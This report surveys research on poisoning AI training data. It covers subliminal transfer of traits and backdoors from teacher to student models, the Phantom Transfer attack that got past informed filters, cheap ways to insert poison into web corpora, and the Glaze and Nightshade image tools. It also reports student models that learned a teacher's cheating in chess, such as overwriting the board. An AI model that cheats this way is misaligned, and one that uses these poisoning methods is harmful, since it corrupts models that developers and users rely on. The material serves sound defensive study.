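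Student models named owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' news summary *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Misalignment could pass to the student too. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that a student could therefore become misaligned even if its training data contained no misaligned output.

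In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating could transfer from a teacher model to its students through number sequences. They steered the teacher's activations so that it cheated in a chess game it could not win fairly, for example by overwriting the state of the board. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. Students trained on sequences from unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3% of games.

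The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues recount that, in the original study, number sequences from GPT-4.1 did not give a Qwen model the preference for owls. If the numbers had contained a coded message about owls, a capable model from another family might well have learnt it. The signal seems to depend on something the teacher and student share.

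### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same parameters. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core in terms of a small change in parameters, here called Δ, that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each of the student's outputs on the training prompts would move if one parameter changed slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change, parameter by parameter, and adding up the results shows whether the two point the same way:

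Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction unless the two already give the same outputs on the training prompts. This is true whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher got its trait from a small training step that improved its score on some task, the student's step should also improve the student's score on that task, or at least not lower it, even though the student never sees the task.

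Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b. Its answers to number prompts depend on a + b, and its preference for owls grows with b alone. Training has raised the teacher's a by 2 and its b by 1. If a student starts with the same parameters the teacher had and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its a and b will rise equally, and so will its preference for owls. But if training had raised the teacher's a by 3 and lowered its b by 1, both of the student's parameters would still rise, so its preference for owls would grow while the teacher's shrank. Imitation on one subject therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's overall change, but not necessarily towards the teacher on every trait. This guarantee does not apply to a student with a different starting point, where a and b could have entirely different roles.

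The theorem covers one small step, whereas real training takes many. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that most experiments with language models give the teacher its trait through a system prompt or steering. This also departs from the theorem, because a prompted teacher has exactly the same parameters as the student.

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the effect lasts over many steps, using a small network that reads handwritten digits. The teacher learnt the digits with ten of its outputs, while three spare outputs had no assigned meaning. The student started from the same parameters and trained only on random noise to match the three spare outputs. It then classified real digits correctly 55% of the time on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of steps, the student's training moved it very slightly in the direction that would teach it digits.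 When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs just as well as before. A defender cannot easily copy this fix, because it requires examples of the trait.

A teacher's spare outputs reveal a lot about it when probed with noise. Zhang and Chen also tested a more realistic channel, in which the student matched the teacher only on ordinary digit recognition. The teacher's hidden fault was confusing trousers with sandals in a separate set of clothing pictures. A narrow network of the simplest kind reproduced the fault about 41% as often as its teacher did. Wider ones reproduced it less often, and convolutional networks, a standard design for images, hardly did so at all. Networks designed for quantum computers passed on nearly all of it. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to pass on the fault. Zhang and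 Chen conclude that the part of the teacher's change that matters for the fault must also show up in the outputs the student copies.

### An unreliable effect in language models

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in open models, but the results varied widely. They trained each student on 10,000 filtered outputs. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training meant to favour them. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves generally transmitted the preference less well than numbers.

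The training could also damage the model in ways a developer might well notice. On questions about animals, the share of Qwen's answers that properly named one fell from about 99% to about 50%. There was little to notice in the data itself. A simple classifier that van der Weijden and colleagues trained to tell the teacher's sequences from the control's reached an AUROC of 53%, barely above guessing.

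*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) poses a stronger challenge. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The preference was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% of the time without it. The untrained model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

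The digit experiments did not use LoRA, so subliminal learning can occur without it. But those students matched the teacher's exact numerical outputs, which contain far more information than a sample of text. The objection is stronger for language models because the students in *Beyond Owls* all used LoRA, and OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so outsiders cannot check whether the original GPT results depended on LoRA.

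Several experiments in *Beyond Owls* also gave the student more than text to learn from. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's, so it had acquired part of the backdoor. It learnt from 90,000 sequences and the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A version with a different kind of teacher and only the written text took 4.5 million sequences. When the task was to predict the output of an arbitrary mathematical function, the student made some progress with the probabilities and none with text alone. Text alone was enough to improve an existing skill. For example, training on ordinary answers from a teacher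 that had been trained to count letters raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

### Phantom Transfer and the limits of filtering

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a modified form of subliminal learning could work as a practical attack. The researchers replaced the number sequences with a teacher model's brief answers to ordinary instructions, taken from a standard set of 52,000. They prompted the teacher to be concise and to favour a target: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They then removed answers that a word list or a second model connected with the target. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief.

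Unlike the original effect, the preference transferred between model families. When the training data came from a Gemma 3 teacher, the attack that favoured Reagan succeeded 96% of the time in Qwen3-14B and 74% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% in a Gemma 4 model. The success rate was zero in models trained on clean versions of the data.

The team then tested defences against its own attack, with more help than a real defender could expect. One was an informed filter, a language model that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often two student models trained on data from the Gemma 3 teacher named the target when asked for a favourite. For the comparison column, the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random.

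| Student | Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

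The informed filter found less than 6% of the poisoned examples for any target, although every example in the dataset was poisoned. The same kind of filter removed all of the Hitler persona examples and almost no clean ones, so it works when the examples contain something recognisable. Eight other data-level defences did little better. One of them, a classifier trained on labelled poison for the same four targets, stopped the Stalin attack but left the others with success rates between 34% and 56%.

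Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defences marginal. That is fair for the filter, but paraphrasing lowered the average across the eight rows from 58% to 36%. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. A developer who relied on paraphrasing would still have a noticeably biased model.

Phantom Transfer may work differently from the original effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the original signal, and argues that only a student with the same starting parameters can recover the trait from such a signal. Phantom Transfer, however, survived paraphrasing and a change of model family. Draganov and colleagues suggest that most models learn similar associations in pretraining, so they associate the same faint habits of wording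 and framing with the same target. If so, the data is related to the target, but too weakly for a filter to recognise. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) also found transfer through faithful paraphrases, strongly for two of five animal preferences, but could not rule out slight differences in meaning.

The attack needs a large share of the training data. With the same kind of instructions, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, which suggests that the share of poisoned examples matters here, not the number. This differs from the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, but agrees with the evidence that clean data can dilute attempts to shift a model's opinions. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports little change until the amount of poisoned data reaches a critical level, then a sharp decline. Slipping a few hundred examples into a large dataset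 would probably achieve nothing.

A backdoored version, which used a half-poisoned dataset, made the model favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. This version also got past the informed filter and survived paraphrasing. Against the ordinary attack, testing the finished models worked better than filtering the data. When the researchers questioned those models directly, a judge model flagged 100% of evaluations as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questioning was much less effective against the backdoored version.

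### Text that teaches a secret it does not contain

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues taught models responses that never appeared in the pretraining data, using a principle close to the one in the theorem. Training on a text changes a model's parameters in a certain direction, and two unrelated texts can change them in similar directions. The researchers calculated the change that a secret prompt and response would produce, then used an algorithm to search for other text that would produce a similar change. A model that trains on this other text learns some of the secret without seeing it.

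The poisoned model did not need the same starting parameters as the model used to design the text. However, the poisoner must know the poisoned model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. These details are public for many open models but often secret for commercial ones. In one experiment on a 360-million-parameter model, the poison made up about 150,000 of the training tokens, or 0.003%.

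This attack is weaker than it sounds. The secrets were random tokens, and the researchers checked whether the right token was among the model's 20 most probable predictions, so the model would not necessarily have written it. That is enough to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but far from making an assistant carry out a harmful instruction. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that putting the secret itself in the data taught it more effectively, so the indirect method is better hidden but weaker. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters.

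### Who could use a hidden signal

The original effect is of little use to a stranger who posts web pages. They would need the target's base model, would have to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset, and could not count on the trait appearing under a different system prompt.

A company that sells generated data for fine-tuning a popular open model is better placed. It can download the same base model its customers use, give it a trait and sell the filtered output. Many customers fine-tune with LoRA, the method under which the effect is best documented. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that neutral-looking synthetic data, in domains such as stories and code, could transmit chosen social biases. If Phantom Transfer holds up, the supplier does not need to know which model the customer will train. But the supplier normally delivers text without the teacher's probabilities, which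 rules out the strongest form of transfer in *Beyond Owls*. Most of the traits that have passed through text alone are preferences, and Cloud and colleagues called theirs simplistic, according to Nature Asia.

Developers that use one of their models to train the next have access to all of the teacher's output probabilities. The original effect can reach a successor that starts from the same base model, but probably not one pretrained from scratch. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait that reached the first student weakened slowly over later generations without disappearing. An intruder or dishonest employee could exploit this by tampering with one teacher, though an unnoticed fault in the teacher could spread the same way without an attacker. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass through scores, from a model that only judges a student's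 answers during reinforcement learning, although this happened for only some pairs of traits.

For defenders, these results make a dataset's origin as important as its content. Using a teacher from a different model family should block most of the original effect, but not Phantom Transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that detected and prevented subliminal transfer without harming performance on the intended task. The tests of this method covered traits the researchers had planted.

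The informed filter missed at least 94% of the Phantom Transfer data. A record of which model generated the dataset, what base model it was built on, and what instructions it was given would have exposed the data immediately. But a supplier willing to poison data can also falsify the record, and even an accurate record will not reveal a fault in the teacher that nobody has found. A developer that generates its own data avoids the risk of a falsified record, but still has to test the teacher.

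## Getting poisoned text into a training corpus

A company that sells generated data delivers it directly to the developer, but text posted on the web reaches the training data only if crawlers collect it and filters keep it. Anthropic thinks attackers are limited more by access to the training data than by the number of documents they need to poison. It gave the example of an attacker who can guarantee that one poisoned page will be included, and who could then simply make that page longer.

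### Web addresses that change hands

Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do so. They studied ten large image datasets. Such a dataset is often published as a list of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because copyright, privacy and the cost of storage discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Users have to download the images from the original sites.

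The dataset's list of addresses stays the same, but the content at an address can change. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the dataset later get the new pictures with the old captions. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different things at the same address.

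Between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in the ten datasets were on expired domains, and the share tended to be higher in older datasets. For $1,000, an attacker could have taken control of at least 0.01% of the largest dataset and at least 0.6% of one of the smallest. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. One dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, so on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

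To check whether people still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request for a picture, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had already attacked two of the datasets this way, and found none.

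Carlini and colleagues' other route was to poison text through Wikipedia, which forbids crawlers on its live pages and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before the revert keeps the vandalized text permanently. They estimated from past edits that an attacker could get malicious text into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other language editions they examined was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expected bans and limits on the rate of editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

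Wikipedia also makes up a much smaller share of training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words in the training data for BERT, an early language model. In Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, it accounts for 0.067% of the documents, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

### What the dataset maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended that they publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The user's software then hashes each file it downloads and discards any that don't match. Six of the ten datasets now include the hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the download tool that had made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

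The check can discard much of a dataset. One of the datasets originally had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though many sites had presumably just resized or re-encoded their pictures. A looser fingerprint that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a picture to fool it.

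For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy's release so that trusted editors' corrections could be added first. They estimated that editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to how the copies are made.

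The notifications improved existing datasets but did not set a standard for new ones. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version came without hashes, and an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled at least 0.01% of each.

Hashes also solve only part of the problem for language models. Common Crawl, the public web archive, stores the pages themselves, so a later change of ownership doesn't affect the stored copy. But a hash can't show whether a page was already poisoned when the crawler first collected it. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare with and no editor who could spot a malicious change. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other open corpora, FineWeb and DCLM.

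### Public comments and the HalfLife estimate

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines a route into this kind of corpus: comments that strangers leave on other people's web pages. The attacker doesn't have to own a site or know which pages a crawler will visit. To estimate how often a comment would end up in training data, the researchers developed a method called HalfLife, which multiplies three probabilities:

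P(included) = P(page can take a comment) × P(comment reaches the extracted text) × P(page passes the filters)

Researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comments and, in saved copies, replaced the comments they found with short poisoned passages. They then ran the copies through the public tools used to build Dolma 3. The first tool extracts the main text and drops menus and similar page elements. Filters then apply rules about features such as length and repetition, keep only English pages, and score the remaining pages for quality. Deduplication, the final step, removes repeated documents but had no effect on the result.

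The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a million crawled pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | about 24,400 |
| The page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | about 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | about 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | about 1,340 |

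The overall probability is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 187,000 pages. To allow for a lower probability, the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those tries would fail immediately because the page has no comments. The attacker would need only roughly 6,300 comments to appear and stay up.

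The attack would be harder than this for several reasons. The 3.4% covers all pages with comments, including those where a stranger could not add one. In a larger sample, at most 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to look through about 820,000 pages. The researchers never posted on real sites, so they could not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would remove. The sampled pages all came from a crawl, so the estimate does not account for the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the comment appears.

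The paper also compares its 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and concludes that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia. This is true of total exposure, but an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in Common Crawl to reach that total.

The more worrying finding for defenders is that the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the comments, so they reduced the amount of poison only by reducing the amount of text overall. 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with their original comments, compared with 5.5% after the researchers inserted the poison, a difference they did not consider significant.

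Rewriting web text with a language model removed gibberish but kept most false claims. When the poison paired a trigger with a harmful answer, the answer survived rewriting 70% of the time but the trigger only 6.7%, so most of these examples lost the cue meant to activate the backdoor. The triggers were artificial strings, however, so the test doesn't show how rewriting would affect a backdoor activated by ordinary text.

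Poison that gets into the corpus may still have little effect on the finished model. The researchers trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over another. In one test of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the clean model chose the favoured company 52.5% of the time and the poisoned model chose it 71.5% of the time. Ordinary instruction tuning shrank that gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6. The smallest model kept more of the bias, with a gap of 7.4 points after tuning.

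The researchers also examined advertising as a way to put text on other people's pages, but it failed. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the stored pages contain mostly empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. A crawler that loads advertisements as a browser does also collected no text written by an advertiser, since most of the advertisements sit in separate frames whose content the crawler cannot read as part of the page.

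### Poisoned text already in public archives

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. By 2026, deliberately bad text had reached at least two public collections. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI use against crawlers. One, called Poison Fountain, gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Others are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless series of generated pages.

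The researchers found eight working sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from the tarpit Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers. The one independent Poison Fountain site among the eight did not appear in Common Crawl. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine.

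Fourteen documents in six months is a small number for a service built to poison training data, and it supports Anthropic's view that access is the main difficulty. But AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect, so the real number could be much higher. The documents contain errors and no hidden trigger, so the 250-document result doesn't indicate how many would be needed to affect a model.

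Pages in Common Crawl can be filtered out before training, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the part of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages. They found one of the 36 among more than 443 million documents. That is close to the 3% of archived Nepenthes pages that passed their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters. The result is a small but useful check on laboratory estimates of how many pages survive filtering, though one page of nonsense is very unlikely to have harmed any model.

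They also ran samples of the tools' output and of genuine text through reconstructions of the filtering used for three open corpora. The table shows the share of documents that passed.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
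| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text passed two of the three sets of filters more often than ordinary crawled pages did, partly because only 28% of those pages were in English, which the filters require. Genuine technical documentation is a fairer comparison because most of the poisoned text imitates it, and FineWeb's filters rejected the genuine documentation more often than the poisoned text. DCLM-baseline rejects nearly all text, poisoned or not. Its quality classifier, scored separately, approved 42.6% of the poisoned text but only 11.2% of real English pages.

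The differences between columns also show how much the HalfLife estimate depends on the developer. If 0.2% of pages passed the filters instead of 5.5%, an attacker would have to try about 5 million pages to place 250 documents. The two studies sampled different pages, so this figure is only a rough guide.

Filters for code did no better at finding errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found defects, such as broken logic or misused software functions, in 66.5% of the documents. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Those filters check a program's form, and almost all the poisoned programs were valid in form. This test assumes that somebody has uploaded the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's data comes from repositories, not web pages.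 The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks known to work on models. It passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals.

### Filtering by origin

If filters cannot recognise bad content from its form, developers can check where it came from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests stripping comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare a page with earlier copies to find new comments. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post. About 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so changing that program could protect much of the web. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues add that operators of poisoning sites often announce them publicly, which gives developers addresses to block. They also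 recommend checking facts and testing code, which would catch errors from unknown sites but takes far more work.

Blocking known propaganda sites can still leave propaganda in a corpus. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes training data for a model covering many European languages. The model's developers looked through the 300 most common web domains for each language and blocked Russian state-controlled media that spread propaganda, but they still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text.

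## Glaze and Nightshade, poisoning tools built for artists

Opponents of AI who want to run a tarpit or a Poison Fountain site need a website and some technical skill. Visual artists have had an easier option since March 2023, when computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Glaze, a free program that alters a picture before its owner posts it. The same group, led by Ben Zhao, released Nightshade in January 2024. Zhao's team gave the public tools for poisoning other people's models, while most poisoning researchers attack their own models in a laboratory.

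Glaze is a defence against style mimicry, in which somebody fine-tunes an open image generator on one artist's pictures to produce new ones in the same style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Nightshade targets the companies that train general-purpose image generators on pictures scraped from the web.

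### A faint change with a large effect

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. A component called a feature extractor converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the model learns which features go with which words. Two pictures can look the same to a person but have very different features. Both tools search for a faint change that moves a picture's features towards those of another picture:

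choose δ to minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(t)), keeping the visible size of δ below p

Here x is the artist's picture, δ is the change, F is the feature extractor and t is the target picture. The limit p uses a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people. The program adjusts δ over several hundred small steps, each bringing the changed picture's features closer to the target's.

The tools differ in their choice of t. For Glaze, t is the artist's own picture, redrawn by a model in another style. A realistic charcoal portrait might become an abstract painting, for example. Since the subject and composition stay roughly the same, nearly all of the permitted change goes into the style. Earlier programs for hiding faces from facial recognition shifted every kind of feature at once and failed when the team tried them on art.

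Nightshade alters a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog and keeps a caption about a dog, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough of these pictures draws cats when people ask for dogs. The poison changes the model's response to an ordinary word for every user, so it isn't a backdoor.

### Glaze in the team's own tests

The team tested Glaze on the work of four living artists and 195 historical ones, using two open models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega. They then asked artists to judge a sample of the imitations. For living artists imitated with Stable Diffusion, the judges rated the protection successful 94.3% of the time, compared with 4.6% for untreated pictures. An incoherent or ugly imitation also counted as successful protection, since a forger could not sell it.

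Artists who have been posting for years cannot apply Glaze to pictures that forgers have already downloaded, but its success rate was still 87.2% when only a quarter of the forger's pictures were treated. Glaze's success rate was about 92% against Scenario, a commercial service that trains a model on pictures a customer uploads. The team tried several ways of removing the protection, including adding noise and compressing the images, and reported success rates above 85% against all of them. Other researchers later disputed that finding.

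### How many images Nightshade needs

Nightshade's task is harder because a company's dataset may contain hundreds of millions of untreated pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that only a small share of those pictures show any given thing. In one popular set of 600 million, only about 0.1% of captions mention a dog. To change what a model draws for "dog", the poison has to compete mainly with that small share.

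The team attacked four models. They trained one from scratch on 1 million pictures, and updated three existing open models (Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd) with 100,000 new pictures each. Fifty poisoned pictures made the models draw the wrong thing 70% to 80% of the time, and 200 raised this above 84%. A cruder attack, which put false captions on ordinary pictures, needed 750 to 1,000 of them to reach similar rates in the updated models. When the attacker designed the poison on a different model from the one under attack, 200 pictures still worked at least 72% of the time.

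The damage spread to related words, so a user could not avoid it by asking for a "puppy". The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion XL. Distance measures how differently the model represents two words, and each percentage is the share of pictures that showed the wrong thing, according to a classifier.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Words in the group | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
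|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models already scored up to 8% on this measure, so the last row shows no detectable damage. Poisoning also affected some related concepts whose association this distance does not capture. For example, a model poisoned on "fantasy art" also failed to imitate the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, although the prompt did not mention fantasy.

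Many attacks together damaged the whole model. When 250 words were each poisoned with 100 pictures, Stable Diffusion XL produced poor images even of untargeted subjects, and with 500 words poisoned, its output was close to random noise. But poisoning 250 words this way takes 25,000 pictures. Added to an update of 100,000 clean pictures, they would make up a fifth of the data, a share that scattered artists would struggle to reach in a commercial dataset.

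The headline figure of about 100 pictures depends on small training runs too. If 0.1% of captions mention a dog, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 100 such captions, and 200 poisoned dog pictures would outnumber the clean ones two to one. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the number of clean pictures of the same or related things. The team estimates that 0.047% of the 600 million pictures, about 280,000, relate to fantasy. If the 2% rule held at that scale, poisoning "fantasy" would take about 5,600 pictures. Poisoning "portrait", to which 3.28% of the pictures relate, would take nearly 400,000.

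Clean data made little difference to the text backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, because clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger. It matters for Nightshade because every ordinary photograph of a dog weakens the false association that the poisoned images create.

### Downloads and damage to commercial models

Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, according to its developers. VentureBeat reported that Glaze had reached 2.2 million downloads by about then, and University of Chicago Magazine later put the figure at almost seven million. The only later figure for Nightshade alone, more than 1.6 million, comes from *University of Chicago lab protects artists*, a short item on the technology site DevX. Download counts are a poor measure of how much poison is in circulation, since one person may install a program several times and treat no pictures, while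 another treats thousands.

No source discussed here documents a commercial image generator that Nightshade has degraded. The evidence of damage comes from the Chicago team's own experiments on open models. The Scenario test shows that Glaze could spoil a commercial service's imitation of one artist, but every picture uploaded in that test was treated, and the effect did not reach other customers. Damage could still have gone unreported, because a company that found poison in a training run would have little reason to announce it and could return to an earlier version of the model before customers noticed.

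### The case for poisoning in self-defence

In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), the developers say they want "not to break models" but to make it more expensive to train on pictures without a licence. If scraped pictures might be poisoned, a licence becomes better value. Artists can also list their work in opt-out registers or post a notice on their websites asking crawlers to stay away, but companies can ignore both, and artists have no reliable way to find out.

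This kind of deterrence does not require much damage, since a company that only suspects poison still has to spend money checking for it. Shan and colleagues add that even a perfect detector would help the artists, because a company that discarded every treated picture would be doing what the pictures' owners had asked.

The advice to users fits poorly with that last argument. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* discourages artists from labelling treated pictures, on the grounds that developers would then filter them out. An artist who only wanted to be excluded from training would welcome that. Leaving the pictures unlabelled makes sense only if some of the poison is meant to enter the training data and harm the model, or if the artist doesn't trust companies to respect a label. Both may be true, but the first makes "not to break models" harder to accept at face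 value.

Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, as The Week's *Nightshade* reports. The comparison fits Glaze better than Nightshade, because with Glaze the person who copies an artist's work is usually the one who ends up with a useless model. A general-purpose model poisoned by Nightshade would fail everyone who asked it for a picture of a dog, including people who had no part in collecting the data.

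Small and open projects have particular reason to worry. The attacker needs an open model to calculate the change to a picture, and the poison generally worked best against that same model, so developers who publish their models make themselves easier targets. Small projects may also be less able to recover. The team estimates that training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, which a large company could afford to spend again and a volunteer project could not. Shan and colleagues would answer that small companies are part of the problem, since several large ones have promised to respect requests not to crawl and the small ones have no incentive to. That is a fair reply to a small company that ignores such requests, but not to a project that tries to respect them and still picks up a treated picture that someone else has reposted.

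The legal position is unclear. Breen's *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* reports the accusation that using Nightshade is akin to illegal hacking. A blog post by the marketing company HubSpot says there is no direct precedent on whether someone may lawfully damage a model this way, though a marketing blog is a weak source on law. Unlike a hacker in the usual sense, the artist doesn't enter anybody's computer, and the company copies the file and chooses to train on it. But the artist may have altered the file specifically to do damage, and having said so publicly could be awkward in a dispute.

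The argument from self-defence also depends partly on whether training on someone's pictures without permission wrongs them. Companies dispute that it does. In a 2025 announcement, the University of Cambridge mentions Stability AI's defence against a claim by the picture agency Getty, and a suit by Disney and Universal against the image company Midjourney. A ruling that such training is lawful would weaken the artists' legal case, though many would still regard the training as theft.

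### Attacks on Glaze

Spawning, a company that builds tools for opting out of AI training, was among the first to claim a way round Glaze. *We tested Glaze art cloaking* says the company needed less than an hour. Its test used eight works by Salvador Dalí, which makes the result weaker evidence against Glaze. The Glaze Project, the Chicago team behind the tool, says Glaze does little to protect styles that the underlying model already knows, and Dalí's is probably one of them.

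Hönig, Rando and colleagues ran a more careful test in 2024, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They studied Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, with five historical artists and five living ones. For each artist, they trained one model on protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals. Crowdworkers who didn't know which model had made which picture then chose the one that looked better or came closer to the artist's style. They would choose the picture from the model trained on protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

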